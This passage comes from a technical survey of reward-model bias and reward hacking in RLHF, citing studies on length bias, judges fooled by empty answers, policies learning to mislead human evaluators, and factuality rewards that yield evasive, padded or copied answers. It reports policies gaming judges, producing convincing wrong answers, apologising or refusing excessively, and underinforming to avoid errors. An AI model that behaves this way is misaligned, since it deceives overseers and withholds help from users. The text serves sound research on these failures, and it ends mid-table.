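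Changing the data can establish a cause, which correlations like these cannot. Singhal and colleagues had earlier removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, so the imbalance caused much of the bias in those two datasets. On WebGPT the reward model's accuracy also dropped to 52.6 per cent, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the data were balanced.

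### Repair by counterfactual examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues repair the reward model by adding training examples in which the shortcut fails. They take a pair in which neither answer has the feature and have GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. Training on the new pair teaches the reward model that an answer can have the feature, such as heavy jargon, and still be rejected. They used 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added some ordinary conversations.

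| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. The repaired models' preferences still differed from people's on nearly a third of pairs. The reward models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so the repair was misdirected for those features, and training made the models favour them too little.

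GPT-4o wrote both the repair examples and the test pairs, using the same instructions. The reward models may therefore have learned to recognise GPT-4o's particular kind of vagueness, which would help less with a policy that is vague in other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test this by training a policy on the repaired models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses the same kind of repair but first uses a trained model to look for the biases, so that researchers don't have to guess which features to test.

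### Removing a bias from inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues change the reward model's internal calculation without retraining it. Just before it outputs a score, a reward model represents the whole answer as a long list of numbers, h, which can be treated as a point in space. If verbose answers lie mostly to one side of concise ones, the line between the two groups' averages gives a direction for verbosity. Fein and colleagues call this direction p, scaled to length one, and subtract the part of h that lies along it:

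h′ = h − (p · h)p

In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The first number no longer affects the score, and the second is unchanged.

This worked well for length. On the mathematics problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy with verbose correct answers rose from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent, while its accuracy with concise ones stayed at about 81 per cent. DeBERTa lost its undeserved advantage on verbose answers, and its accuracy with them fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent. The method also greatly reduced the penalty on expressed uncertainty and, for some models, the preference for options in a certain position in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point.

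Fein and colleagues also tested the length correction in best-of-n selection from 64 answers. With directions calculated from separate prompts, the average correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval. On the mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and accuracy with the four newer models changed by no more than 0.2 points.

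The method worked poorly on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model ranked correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The reward models then preferred the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing the direction for agreement reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions on one set of questions, from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. But on questions it had originally got wrong, the removal also reduced how often it followed correct suggestions, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. The representation of agreement seems to overlap with information the model uses to identify good answers.

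A preference for particular models' writing styles is also likely to be hard to remove. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of one language model compared with others, and all five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. A classifier could partly detect such styles inside the reward models, but no single direction accounted for them. Fein and colleagues did not test for biases toward vagueness or jargon, so it remains unknown whether either has a direction that can be removed.

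## How a scoring error becomes a learned habit

A scorer that scores one answer in fifty incorrectly would do well on most tests. But if a developer trains a policy on its scores, an answer it overrates can become the policy's usual one, because training raises the probability of whatever scores highest.

### From 2 per cent of answers to 75 per cent

The formula given earlier for the ideal trained policy, π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), shows how large the effect can be. It applies when training includes a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers.

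Suppose 2 per cent of the starting policy's answers to a prompt are empty, the substantive answers all get the same score, and a scoring error gives the empty ones one point more. With β at 0.2, the formula multiplies the odds of an empty answer by e^(1/0.2), or about 148. The odds rise from 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204, to 3.03, so the share of empty answers becomes 3.03/4.03, or about 75 per cent.

The penalty doesn't prevent this because it is smaller than the reward gained from the error. The shift raises the average reward by 0.73 points and produces a KL divergence of about 2.4, so the penalty is 0.2 × 2.4, or about 0.48 points.

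The result depends heavily on β and on the size of the error:

| β | Share of empty answers, error of 0.2 points | Share of empty answers, error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 5.3% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 99.8% |

The share of empty answers is lower in practice because substantive answers differ in score. If the substantive scores are normally distributed around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.4, training also favours the best substantive answers, and with β at 0.2 the empty answers reach 29 per cent instead of 75. The formula describes the result of training to completion, and most runs stop earlier.

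Best-of-n selection can amplify the same error without any training. If 2 per cent of a model's answers are empty and an empty answer always scores highest, the user gets an empty answer whenever the n sampled answers include one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 28 per cent for 16 answers and 73 per cent for 64.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

A reward model usually gets many things right, so optimising against it tends to improve quality at first. Over-optimisation begins when the score keeps rising but real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

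The gold score rose, peaked and then declined as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. With a at 1 and b at 0.4, for instance, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and is back to its starting level at about 148. A KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given distance, but brought no measurable improvement in the gold score there. In that experiment, the penalty was useful only for limiting how far the policy moved.

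The problem also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

More preference data postpones the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

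√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so once K is well above log M, moving the policy further brings risk and no benefit. When data are the constraint, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 40 per cent.

The test used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, but plain log M explained 99.0 per cent. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the growth is slow than that it follows a square root. Collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model also helps, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that the gains shrink with each round.

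Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, show a similar rise and fall in best-of-n selection, measuring quality by the share of correct answers. A three-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems, and a reward model picked from its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent when the reward model chose from 512 answers. On difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to larger samples containing stranger answers, on which the reward model is less reliable.

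Their remedy is to lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. On the mathematics problems, accuracy then peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent with 512 answers. On the difficult tasks, accuracy still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 per cent, while choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward gave 22.1 per cent.

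### Judges that accept answers with no content

An LLM judge can overrate an answer that says nothing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge was comparing the policy's answers with reference answers. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and no longer contained any attempt at a solution, yet the judge consistently marked them correct.

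Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten responses with no content. On questions from mixed subjects, the average false-positive rate was 66 per cent for Llama 3 70B, 10 per cent for GPT-4o and below 1 per cent for Claude 4. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped considerably, but a judge needs the question to score substance.

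Training the judge on such answers largely fixed the problem. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The smaller of their two new judges accepted none of the ten responses on the mixed questions and at most 2.9 per cent on a set of open-domain questions. It still agreed closely with people on normal answers (κ = 0.90). The ten test responses were not in the training data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases.

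This repair relies on using the opening sentences of solutions as negative examples. Nobody needs to check these, because an opening sentence is almost never a correct answer. Padded essays are harder to label because people disagree about how much padding makes a text empty.

### Which flaws a policy finds

Many judges have flaws that no policy ever exploits. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

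exposure = N × p × FPR

Here N is the number of answers the policy generates per training step, p is the share of those answers that follow a given degenerate pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of undeserved rewards for that pattern per step at the start of training.

The policy normally produced very few degenerate answers, only 19 in 174,760. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it to produce 14 patterns of such answers, at different rates in different runs, and then trained it with GRPO against one of seven judges. The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2.

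Further runs with only two planted patterns tested the formula more directly. The researchers chose the pairs so that exposure pointed to one pattern and one of its two factors pointed to the other. Two of these runs, with N at 256, were as follows:

| | Share of answers | Judge's false-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, pattern A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
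| Run 1, pattern B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Run 2, pattern C | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| Run 2, pattern D | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Predictions based on exposure, recorded before training, were correct in all six such runs. In four other runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, and exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three of them.

The false-positive rate alone still separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. The false-positive rate also matters more later in training. In six runs the policy learned a second pattern after the first, and each time the second had a higher false-positive rate. If a developer fixes only the flaw with the highest exposure, the policy may therefore learn to exploit another.

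### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

All the exploitation in the main runs took place on hard prompts, which the starting policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The likely reason is the way GRPO compares answers within a group. The judge gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. If it accepts a share q of a group of eight, the advantage of an accepted answer is

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

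If a degenerate answer is the only one of the eight the judge accepts, its advantage is about 2.5. If the judge also accepts five honest answers, the advantage drops to about 0.5. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted on average about a fifth of the answers to hard prompts and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

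The judge's rejections count too. Averaged over both outcomes, a pattern's advantage is proportional to

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

If an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation. For a pattern that the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time, the average advantage is 1.0 if the judge accepts 20 per cent of all answers, and slightly negative if it accepts 64 per cent. Training therefore reinforces the pattern when the policy can't solve the problem, but the pattern does a little worse than an honest attempt when the policy usually can.

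These results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained without a KL penalty on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources. The three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation, so the experiment predicts which flaw a policy will find first, but not how often policies find flaws that nobody planted.

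Vacuous prose would not need to be planted, because language models already write plenty of it. But the second formula suggests that a judge that is equally lenient with everything does little harm. In the slop test described earlier, GPT-5 accepted about 88 per cent of the texts that the editors had called slop and 92 per cent of all texts, so slop as a whole would have had a slightly negative advantage. The risk comes from particular kinds of empty answer that a judge accepts more often than good answers, and an average error rate doesn't reveal those kinds.

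### Habits in open-ended answers

In conversation, a policy can exploit a judge with text that looks like an ordinary reply. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. An LLM judge of the same size compared each prediction with what the person had said, and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information.

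The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 points, or 1.8 when the model reasoned before replying. Two people then compared 100 of each model's lines with the real ones without knowing which was which. The starting model had a win rate of 36.5 per cent, and the models trained on the judge's scores won no comparisons. A model trained directly on the real lines reached 47 per cent, so the task was not too hard.

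The models trained with the judge wrote very long replies, kept reaffirming details of the conversation and asked needless clarifying questions. The scoring may explain some of the padding, because a longer reply is more likely to include the required information and loses no points for the rest. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the models learned other tricks. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use for training.

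Excessive caution can also become a habit. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes over-optimised policies whose answers improve at first, then become redundant or overcautious. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had learned to score responses containing apologies highly, and the policy kept apologising until training collapsed. Apologies are often appropriate, so a reward model can easily learn to overrate them.

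A strong KL penalty suppresses such habits, but Miao and colleagues argue that it also prevents useful changes. They instead train the reward model to discard information that doesn't help to predict people's choices, and penalise answers whose internal representations are far from those of the starting policy's answers. This resembles Yu and colleagues' remedy, applied during training. In tests on Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, their full method was compared with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. It won 66 per cent of comparisons and lost 10 per cent on helpfulness prompts, and won 43 per cent and lost 16 per cent on harmlessness prompts, with the rest tied. GPT-4 has biases, so these win rates don't prove that the answers had more substance.

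### Convincing answers that are wrong

The policies that Lyu and colleagues studied stopped attempting the problem, which a person would notice at once. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with judges that saw the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. The results for a policy with half a billion parameters and three judges from one model family were:

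| Judge's parameters | Answers the judge accepted, before and after training | Answers that were correct, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| 3 billion | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| 7 billion | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

The wrong answers were often fluent. One that the largest judge accepted was right at every step except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The larger judges were harder to fool, but even with the largest, the policy's answers became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

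Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers to check whether the judges had caused the poor results. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 5.4 percentage points, a gain it had not made with any judge. The smaller policy did not measurably improve, so its flat accuracy with the largest judge may only reflect its limited ability or the short training. But its accuracy did not collapse either, so the weaker judges probably caused the drops to 9 and 25 per cent.

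People may be open to the same kind of persuasion. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about stories roughly 5,000 tokens long. The model chose one of two answers to each question and argued for it. Human evaluators, who could read the story, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. A second model wrote programs, which other evaluators had ten minutes to check. The first model's reward came from reward models trained on human judgements, and the second was rewarded when its programs passed the two simplest tests.

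After PPO training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs, although accuracy barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators' false-positive rate rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with a reward model built for the task. For programs, it rose by 18.3 points. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and its programs became harder to read. Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard RLHF.

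Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disputed that description. During training, the program cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't check it, so training could reinforce little except persuasive argument.

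Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model, giving both models the full text. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, but the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompts. The researchers did not repeat the human evaluation, test the task-specific reward model or retrain the programming model, although about a third of its prompts had also been shortened.

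Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model deliberately, because real evaluators have too little time to check long documents and many training systems shorten their inputs. They added that they had neither prompted the model to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of weak supervision, but the paper had not mentioned these limits. The evaluators did have the full stories, so their higher error rate is still evidence that a model trained this way can mislead people, but it is weak evidence that RLHF has this effect when the scorer can check the answer. A judge that scores an answer's substance without access to its source has much the same limitation as the reward model in the original experiment.

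## How factuality rewards produce short, evasive or padded answers

The obvious remedy for persuasive wrong answers is to give the scorer access to evidence, as factuality rewards do. A program splits an answer into separate claims, looks for support for each one in search results or a supplied document, and sets the reward by how many claims have support. The basic measure is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. Precision does not penalize omissions, and it gives a true claim about the wrong subject as much credit as one the reader needed. A policy can therefore raise its score by leaving out doubtful claims or adding irrelevant true ones.

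### The arithmetic of precision

An answer's precision is the share of its claims that are supported. An answer with one safe, supported claim scores 1.0, while an answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.9, although it tells the reader far more.

Some stricter schemes reward an answer only if every claim in it is right. Suppose a policy gets each claim right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. An answer with two claims then earns the reward about 90 per cent of the time, and an answer with ten claims only about 60 per cent.

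Adding one to the denominator removes the advantage of the single safe claim. Under S/(1+T), that claim scores 0.5 and an answer with nine correct claims out of ten scores 0.82. But padding also raises this reward. An answer with five correct claims out of six scores 5/7, or 0.71, and adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 15/17, or 0.88. Plain precision would also rise, from 0.83 to 0.94, because the extra claims dilute the error. But once an answer has no errors, adding correct claims leaves precision at 1.0, while S/(1+T) keeps rising slightly.

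A claim that has probability p of being right raises the expected value of S/(1+T) whenever

p > S/(1+T)

Adding a claim to an answer that scores 0.71 therefore raises the score, on average, if the claim has a better than 71 per cent chance of being right. General claims about a person's profession are more likely to meet that threshold than details of an obscure person's life.

### Fewer errors and less content

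In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models using GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward. An LLM judge checked each claim against reference documents. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B before and after training. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the share that were correct.

| Test | Answers with no wrong claim | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
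|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 47%, 79% | 8.5, 4.2 | 7.1, 3.9 |
| LongFact (detailed questions on many topics) | 38%, 73% | 22.6, 14.7 | 20.3, 14.3 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 5%, 44% | 16.6, 8.0 | 4.8, 6.1 |

After training, the average LongFact answer had about two fewer wrong claims and six fewer correct ones. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which the model avoids errors by giving brief or uninformative answers. The biographies are a partial exception, since their number of correct claims rose. But an answer with no claims counted as correct, and the trained model refused about 30 per cent of the biography questions, so refusals may account for most of the 44 per cent.

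The reward already included a penalty of up to 0.2 for low information density, but it was too small to matter. With 95 per cent accuracy per claim, the two-claim answer would still have an expected reward of 0.70 after the full penalty, compared with 0.60 for a ten-claim answer with no penalty. The penalty was also misdirected, because the judge's instructions called for the full penalty when an answer was sufficient but had no extra details.

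Wang and colleagues tried two other rewards for informativeness. In one, a judge compared the policy's answer with the original model's, ignoring accuracy, and gave a point if the policy's was more informative. This hardly changed the number of claims. They suggest that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. The other reward was the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. It made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the three versions on all three tests.

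Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar loss of content with a truthfulness reward that averages a small model's scores for individual claims instead of using an all-or-nothing rule. When this was the only factual reward, precision on a set of Wikipedia-based questions rose from 44 to 72 per cent, but recall, which measures the number of supported facts against a fixed target, fell from 66 to 37 per cent. An LLM judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 37 per cent of comparisons on LongFact and 15 per cent on Factory, a harder set of questions.

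### True facts about something else

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent both thin answers and irrelevant ones:

r = S/(1+T) + λ log(1+S) + μw

The first term is the smoothed precision described above. The second rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less. In the third, w is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Checking one answer originally took about two minutes, too slow for training that scores thousands of new answers, so the researchers ran the steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

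They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of the terms. The figures are averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
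| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained with the precision term alone lost to the original on overall quality. Its answers contained more supported claims than before, so brevity does not explain the loss. Rewarding detail as well raised precision further but lowered the win rate even more. Chen and colleagues found more general statements in the answers that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

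The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4 per cent and lowered precision by less than two points. But when the weight on detail rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the win rate dropped below 50 per cent again.

The win rate is a poor guide to accuracy. In the same tests, a reasoning model called QwQ won 68 per cent of comparisons with a similar model whose precision was 13 points higher. The win rate is more useful as a rough check on relevance, which precision does not measure. No people checked the answers, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the cost.

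### Five methods on the same test

Such gains may depend on the details of training and testing. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) could not fully reproduce any of the five published methods they tried, including Chen and colleagues', which they call FactGRPO. They then trained the same Llama model with each method and scored all the results with the same tools. The table gives the figures for 490 biography requests.

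| Method | What the training signal favours | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Supported and relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 10.6 |
| FLAME | Precision | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 9.7 |
| FactAlign | Precision and up to 100 supported claims | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 10.4 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, refusals and format | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 10.0 |
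| FactGRPO | S/(1+T), relevance and format | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 9.0 |
| FAITH | Correct short answers | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.4 |

Amatya and colleagues found no method that clearly beat the untrained model overall. After irrelevant claims were removed, FactGRPO had a small but significant advantage on a measure combining precision and recall (0.342 against 0.325), but this was no longer significant when they raised the recall target from 20 claims to 23. They argue from these results that the rewards favour length, format or brevity more than factuality.

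FAITH had the highest precision because its biographies averaged only three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. The reward was probably not the main cause of the short biographies, since an earlier stage of training on short model answers had already reduced the length to three words.

Such a model's precision score depends on how the test treats answers that make no claims. On a set of general factual instructions, FAITH's precision was 10 per cent when these answers scored zero and 78 per cent when they were left out. These figures imply a precision of about 97 per cent if answers without claims counted as correct, as they did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

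FactGRPO also rewarded filler, which Amatya and colleagues define as supported claims that don't address the prompt. When prompted for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model wrote that it had no information about him, explained what garden designers do and named three famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. The relevance term can add at most 0.1, which is less than the 0.17 that ten irrelevant claims added in the arithmetic above. Across the biographies, the average reward rose with the number of filler claims.

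An automatic judge found filler in 36 per cent of FactGRPO's biographies, and at least as often, up to 46 per cent, in those from the other methods that gave long answers. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the number of supported claims per biography by 1.1 for FactGRPO and 1.4 for the untrained model. So the 36 per cent doesn't show that the reward taught the model to write filler. It is also probably too high. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55 per cent of the judge's "irrelevant" labels.

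The study is a weak test of Chen and colleagues' method in particular. The reproduction ran for 400 steps, 11 per cent of the original training, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the model had little chance to learn either the intended behaviour or the filler. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that this run shows only the effect of about a tenth of the training. They also ran each method once, on one eight-billion-parameter model.

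Their full-size reproduction of FLAME, on a model with 70 billion parameters, is more informative about whether factuality training reduces helpfulness. As in the original paper, factual precision was higher than with the standard method. But the model won only 38 per cent of helpfulness comparisons, whereas the original paper reported 51 per cent and concluded that factuality training did not reduce helpfulness. The researchers had to replace the original judge and reward models, which may explain part of the difference.

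### Paying for what the answer should contain

A policy can satisfy a general reward for detail with any true facts. A more exact approach is to list what a good answer to each question should include. Much of the team behind the all-or-nothing reward tried this in a follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Two language models wrote a list of required and optional points for each question, and a third merged the lists. The coverage score is

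C = 0.8 × (required points covered / required points)

until the answer covers every required point. It can then earn up to 0.2 more for optional ones.

For the earlier radiator question, the required points might be to turn off the heating, open the valve with a key and close it when water appears. Checking the boiler pressure could be optional. The plain answer covers two required points and scores 0.53, and the padded answer scores the same. The answer with the safety explanation covers everything and scores 1.0. Coverage therefore rewards the useful addition but not the padding, which a fixed length penalty could not do. Because coverage doesn't penalise padding, something else must keep answers short.

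Wang and colleagues compared several rewards on two models. In the table, "Support" is 1 if no sentence in the answer is unsupported and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Qwen: fully supported answers | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: claims | DeepSeek: fully supported answers | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 21% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| Support | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 51% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
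| Support, detail, relevance | 31% | 0.42 | 19.9 | 50% | 0.22 | 8.9 |
| Support, coverage, relevance | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 38% | 0.46 | 17.8 |
| Coverage | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 15% | 0.53 | 34.5 |

Training with the support reward alone produced more answers free of unsupported sentences, but the answers covered less of what the question required. Adding detail and relevance terms like those of Chen and colleagues recovered only part of the lost coverage. A reward weighted 0.5 for support, 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for relevance improved on the original models in both respects. It also raised Qwen's win rate in creative writing against a fixed competitor from 21 to 29 per cent, whereas the support reward alone lowered it to 11 per cent.

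The coverage reward instead produces longer answers that expose readers to more errors. Training on coverage alone raised the number of claims in Qwen's answers from 16 to 36 and cut the share of answers with every claim supported from 21 to 10 per cent. Individual claims need not have become less reliable. If all claims were equally likely to be supported, the added length would have cut that share to about 3 per cent. Wang and colleagues also report that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than the other measures did.

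The mixed reward has a similar weakness. A single unsupported sentence loses an answer the whole 0.5 for support, so further unsupported sentences don't lower the reward, while each extra point covered still raises it. The method also depends on the models that write the lists. If they omit a useful point, the policy gets no reward for including it. The researchers used the same procedure to write the lists for testing, so part of the measured gain may reflect what those models tend to include in a complete answer.

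Li and colleagues take their checklist from the original model instead. They sample eight answers to each question, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep the important ones it supports. The checklist therefore doesn't require facts the policy never learned, but it also omits any fact missing from all eight answers. With the checklist as the only factual reward, the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 95 per cent of comparisons on LongFact, although precision fell slightly. Adding the truthfulness reward raised precision well above the original level and kept the win rate at 95 per cent. The original model was easy to beat because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

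When Li and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions, the combined method won 79 per cent of comparisons on LongFact. A much simpler reward for precision and the number of claims won 70 per cent, and precision alone won 30 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore came from rewarding the number of claims rather than from the checklist. But Wang and colleagues' claim-count reward produced poor accuracy, so the effect of counting claims seems to depend on the rest of the training.

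*Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of padding. The team built a checklist for each question from web search results and rewarded answers for the share of the checklist they covered. Without any control on length, answers grew far too long while the reward stayed almost flat. The researchers call this reward hacking, but if the reward hardly rose, the policy gained little from the extra text and was mostly just not penalised for it. They fixed the problem by multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks once an answer passes a set length. Answers covered 73 per cent of the known facts with this factor and 56 per cent without it, so in this case the length control also improved coverage.

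### Copying from the source

When the question comes with source passages, a policy can also avoid errors by copying them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a faithfulness reward, which is the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. A copied sentence nearly always has support. If s_c and s_a are the support rates of copied sentences and of those the model writes itself, and ρ is the share of sentences that it copies, the reward is

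R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If 97 per cent of copied sentences and 90 per cent of the model's own sentences are supported, a policy that copies 40 per cent of its sentences scores 0.93. Copying every sentence raises the score to 0.97 without making the model's own writing more reliable.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward and plain GRPO. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the reward rose from 87 to 99 per cent. The share of copied words rose from 39 to 73 per cent, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The rate at which answers contained the expected facts fell from 45 to 28 per cent.

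The obvious corrections made the answers emptier. The table gives averages over five sets of questions. A sentence counts as vacuous if the checker accepts it when given only the question. An example is "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

| Training | Copied words | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Words per answer | Supported sentences of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
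| None | 28% | 28% | 5% | 97 | 2.2 |
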